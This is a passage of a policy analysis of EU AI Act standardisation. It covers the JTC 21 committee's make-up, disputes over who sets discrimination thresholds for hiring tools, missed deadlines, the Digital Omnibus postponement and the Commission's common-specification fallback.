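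Legal scholars object to letting a standards committee decide what is good enough. Gornet and Maxwell think that only a judge can establish a violation of rights. They cite Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argue that the real rule-making under the Act will happen in standardisation. They also cite Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt on "trustworthiness", which combines ethical values with legal norms. On this view, a committee that turns such a concept into a number makes a political decision in technical language. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that standards should instead require providers to test their systems and disclose the results, so that people with more legitimacy can make the value judgements.

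Consumer and civil society groups have raised similar objections. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi argue that decisions with severe implications for people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process". Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked how anyone could technically translate human rights into standards, and objected to giving the task to private parties with a financial interest in the outcome.

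According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard setters were reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental-rights risks because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Companies have a different reason to avoid numerical limits. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements. So people who want strong protection and people who want light rules can both oppose a fixed limit in a standard, although the first group would still want somebody else to set one.

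Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission should set the thresholds, working with civil society. In their example, a consistent 20% disparity in scores between protected groups would lead to further investigation of a system that evaluates workers, while the threshold for access to medical care might be much lower. A threshold that triggers an investigation is easier to defend than one that triggers a ban, because it leaves room to explain the disparity. The Commission would also be more accountable than a private committee, but it would face the same lack of agreement about what the number should be.

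### Who sits on the committee

The objection to a private committee is stronger if one side dominates it. For *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they were involved in JTC 21 and found 143. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16%), and civil society for 13 (9%).

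However, the European Commission says that more than half of JTC 21's experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or academia. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent them in March 2025.

Neither figure is a reliable count. Corporate Europe Observatory could find only people who mention the committee online, and the questionnaire covered only those who answered it. The categories also differ, so a self-employed consultant might count as industry in the first and as independent in the second. The Commission holds no official statistics, but it told Corporate Europe Observatory in writing that industry "still represents the majority of participants", so an industry majority at the start of 2025 is fairly likely.

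A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A company with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, which favours companies that can submit their existing internal policies.

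The Commission points out, however, that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and that ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU also pays for some of this participation. Its operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but the grants must cover all their standardisation work, from toys to AI.

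Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the necessary expertise. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret.

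On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and noted that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She has no mandate over CEN and CENELEC, so her decision doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that it is the right body to set a limit on discrimination.

### Leaving the choice to the provider

If the standard sets only a process requirement, the committee doesn't have to name a number, and the provider decides how large a gap between the groups is acceptable when the hiring tool goes on sale. The provider has a more direct financial interest in the answer than the committee, which at least includes trade unions and consumer groups.

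Autischer and colleagues assessed their own emotion-recognition system using a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Its accuracy of 68% exceeded their minimum of 60%. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which they considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%, at least 22 points lower than for everyone younger. They left this unresolved because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They still concluded that the system satisfied the questionnaire's fairness requirements.

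They disclosed all this and said that other uses would require a solution first. Their judgement is defensible for an art installation, but the same people built the system, chose the limits and decided that it had met them. A company selling a hiring tool could do the same with much more at stake.

Providers should arguably have some of this freedom, because they know the intended use better than a committee does, and a single limit could be too strict for one job and too lenient for another. Method requirements can also narrow the freedom considerably. The drafts on quality and risk management already make the provider set and justify its limit, and a standard could also make it include enough people from each group and report the uncertainty. These requirements would expose a test like the one with 200 applicants from group B as inadequate, without JTC 21 having to decide how much discrimination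 is tolerable.

Such a standard would still let a provider choose a limit of ten points and, once cited, would give that provider the presumption of conformity. A court could still find discrimination, but usually only after a rejected applicant had complained. The applicant would first have to suspect the gap, but the instructions for use, which state the tool's accuracy, go to the employer.

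## Late standards, postponed duties and the Commission's fallback

A company that sells a hiring tool can't yet follow a cited standard on bias, data or accuracy, because JTC 21 hasn't finished one. The Commission's first request, M/593, set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards, about fifteen months before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026.

CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The second request, M/613, gave them until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and they missed that one too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) lists both failures. Slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for the Council put the second deadline in August 2026, which is probably a mistake. Even by then, CEN and CENELEC had adopted only the quality-management standard.

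### The accelerated procedure

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. On 30 September they postponed all new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for having the standards available.

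If JTC 21 skips the vote, any comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. Suppose the draft on bias lets providers test as few people from a small group as they like, and a consumer organisation objects during the enquiry. If the national members still approve the draft and JTC 21 skips the vote, the gap stays in the published text, which the Commission may then cite.

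The Commission partly guards against this by checking each requested draft before its enquiry. It announced these checks at JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, and they make sense if the enquiry text may become the final one. But the Commission checks only whether a draft fits the Act and the request, while the public can object on broader grounds.

The member countries approved EN 18286 in the formal vote, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) by Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat. The online standards shop iTeh Standards lists the vote as closing on 11 June 2026. This fits the adoption date of 12 July, because under CEN's rules a standard counts as ratified one month after the result goes out.

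CEN-CENELEC called direct publication after a positive enquiry exceptional and temporary, but it will become the default under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. A formal vote will be necessary only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. CEN is introducing its reforms in two phases, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026.

In November 2026 CEN-CENELEC also announced the European Agile Specification, a type of document that is faster to produce. Following one would probably not give a provider the presumption of conformity, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as a European standard, and the specification is not one.

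### Where each standard stands

Only one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286, had been published by 21 October 2026. The stages given below for the others come mostly from Danish Standards' overview of 10 July and from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list by Luxembourg's standards body.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
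| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Enquiry finished by July 2026, another vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | With the Commission in July 2026, enquiries planned for September |
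| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

A general standard on accuracy and robustness is missing from the table. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover both subjects in prEN 18229-2 and to open the enquiry in February 2026. By July, Portail Qualité listed that number as the standard on transparency and named no general standard on accuracy and robustness. Its list only covers major projects, so JTC 21 may have moved the subject elsewhere. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) still used the old numbering that month in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar for BSI's customers, so even people in the industry seem to have lost track of the change. The gap in the table is awkward because product criteria matter most for Article 15.

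EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards may take. CEN and CENELEC adopted it almost six months after its enquiry closed, and the Commission cited it three months later. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in January 2027, and the Commission would cite them in April. If the enquiries on bias and datasets opened in September as planned and lasted twelve weeks, adoption would follow in May or June 2027 and citation in August or September. The process would be shorter if the formal vote were skipped and longer if the drafts needed more redrafting.

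The standardisation request, M/613, may expire before the standards on bias and datasets are finished. The Commission adopted it with an expiry date of 28 February 2027, so those standards would probably need an extension or a new request.

### Why the standards are late

Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat, attributes the delays to the complexity and novelty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission, however, told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

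Each side prefers an explanation that doesn't reflect badly on itself, but both explanations can be right. About 200 people registered for that November meeting, yet the group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions. A committee can evidently have many members but few who can write a test for representative data.

Both explanations leave out the Commission's own timing. It ordered the standards more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared in July 2024. Adapting the drafts to that text in the nine months left before the first deadline was never very realistic.

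The JRC brief of 2024 described disputes over scope, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. In December 2025, JTC 21's working group was still reviewing the scope of the risk-management draft, to clarify which organisations it applied to, and working through more than 400 reconsideration requests.

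There is also some evidence that drafts were not good enough. The February 2025 review found problems with technical granularity, and later that year the Commission listed improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could qualify for citation. The drafting team responded by comprehensively rewriting it.

None of these sources names the dispute over process and product requirements as a cause of the delay. The dispute may well have caused some of the arguments about scope and granularity, but that is an inference, and the secretariat lists enough other reasons to explain the delay.

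There is clearer evidence that time pressure affected the content of the standards. The working group on risk management had set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks so that it could finish its main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The catalogue could have listed specific harms for providers to look for, whereas the main draft mostly describes how to look, so the postponement left some concrete content out of the standard. It is unclear whether tests or thresholds were left out of other drafts for the same reason.

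### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only after it had decided that standards and other support were available. The duties would begin six months after that decision for uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without such a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

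The legislature dropped the link and turned these latest possible dates into fixed ones. The Parliament voted for the amended text on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old start date. It gave providers of hiring tools sixteen more months and providers of AI in regulated products twelve.

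The advantage of the original idea was that nobody would have had to comply before the tools existed. But companies would not have known when the duties would start, and those on JTC 21 would have had a reason to work slowly, since an unfinished standard would have postponed their own obligations, at least until the final dates. Fixed dates remove both problems, but they also mean the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standard on bias is late again.

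The case for postponing is mostly about cost. The regulation's second recital attributes a heavier burden than expected to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites sustained industry pressure for postponement and doubts about whether the EU could deliver guidance in time. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). They had good reason to, since the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

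The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argues that the EU has only gained time. She has a point about the standards, because setting a new date doesn't produce a test or settle who may set a limit on discrimination.

Job applicants have a different complaint, because until December 2027 the Act will not require the provider of a hiring tool to check for a twelve-point gap between women and men before selling it. Discrimination law already protects applicants. Late standards justify some delay, but they are a weaker reason to postpone duties that a provider can meet without knowing any threshold, such as keeping technical documentation.

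### Proving compliance without a cited standard

The duties apply from their start date even if the standards are still missing. The public-enquiry draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are meant to support conformity assessment even without harmonised standards. It gives the example of a company that builds AI fall detectors and designs its own approach from a detailed risk assessment.

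The difference is in how much the provider has to explain. If it follows a cited standard, it can name the standard in its technical documentation and show that it met the clauses. Without one, Annex IV of the AI Act requires a detailed description of the solutions it chose for the essential requirements. For the hiring tool with 1,000 test applicants, the provider would have to set out, among other things:

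- why pass rates among qualified applicants are a suitable measure of accuracy;
- why a gap of three points, or five, is acceptable for this use;
- why 200 people from group B are enough to show that the tool stays within that limit;
- how it checked that the training data represent the people who will apply.

An authority can ask to see all this and disagree with any of it, and EN 18286 gives the provider no presumption of conformity on these points. A provider of face recognition must also pay for a notified body.

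A provider can still use the method in a draft standard such as prEN 18228, but doing so brings no legal advantage. JTC 21 is also working on an overview of the planned standards, partly to help companies prepare if the standards arrive late. In November 2025, CEN put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a European standard. The "EN" prefix may confuse some buyers, because it would not give the standard a presumption of conformity either.

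### Common specifications and guidance

The Commission has a way round the standards bodies. Under Article 41, as the legislature adopted it in 2024, the Commission may write common specifications for the essential requirements itself. It must first have requested a standard, and one of the following must be true:

- none of the European standards bodies accepted the request;
- they did not deliver the standards by the deadline;
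- the standards insufficiently address fundamental-rights concerns;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

In every case, the Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard for the requirement in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

The missed deadline satisfies the first set of conditions. The citation of EN 18286 is no obstacle, because that standard concerns Article 17, which common specifications can't cover. The main legal question is therefore what counts as a reasonable period, which Article 41 doesn't define. For risk management and cybersecurity, a citation in spring 2027 would be hard to call unreasonable. The case for common specifications is stronger for accuracy and robustness if JTC 21 has no general draft close to enquiry.

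The third condition matters most for discrimination. Suppose JTC 21 delivers a standard on bias that requires providers to measure the gap between groups but accepts any gap they can justify. The Commission could decide that the standard does too little to protect fundamental rights, refuse to cite it and set its own limit. It would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, in which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats, and submit the text to a committee of member states. This process is more publicly accountable than a standards committee's, so it would partly answer the objection that private experts should not make such choices.

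Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, but they are more binding because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. A badly chosen limit would therefore do more damage in a common specification than in a standard.

Common specifications also have practical drawbacks. If technical expertise is as scarce as the Commission says, the Commission would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as JTC 21. Once it cites a standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the overlapping specifications, so a provider might have to adapt its tests in 2027 and again a year later. Where a draft standard is nearly finished, waiting is probably better. For accuracy, where the alternative may be no standard, a short specification on test sizes and the reporting of uncertainty would be worth writing.

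Guidance is easier to produce. In late 2025 the Commission was already preparing guidance on reporting serious incidents and had scheduled three workshops for its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These documents help a company work out whether the Act applies to its hiring tool and when it must report a problem, but they don't tell it how to test the tool. Even if the Commission published guidance recommending a gap of no more than three points, a provider that stayed within it would get no presumption of conformity and would still have to justify the figure itself.
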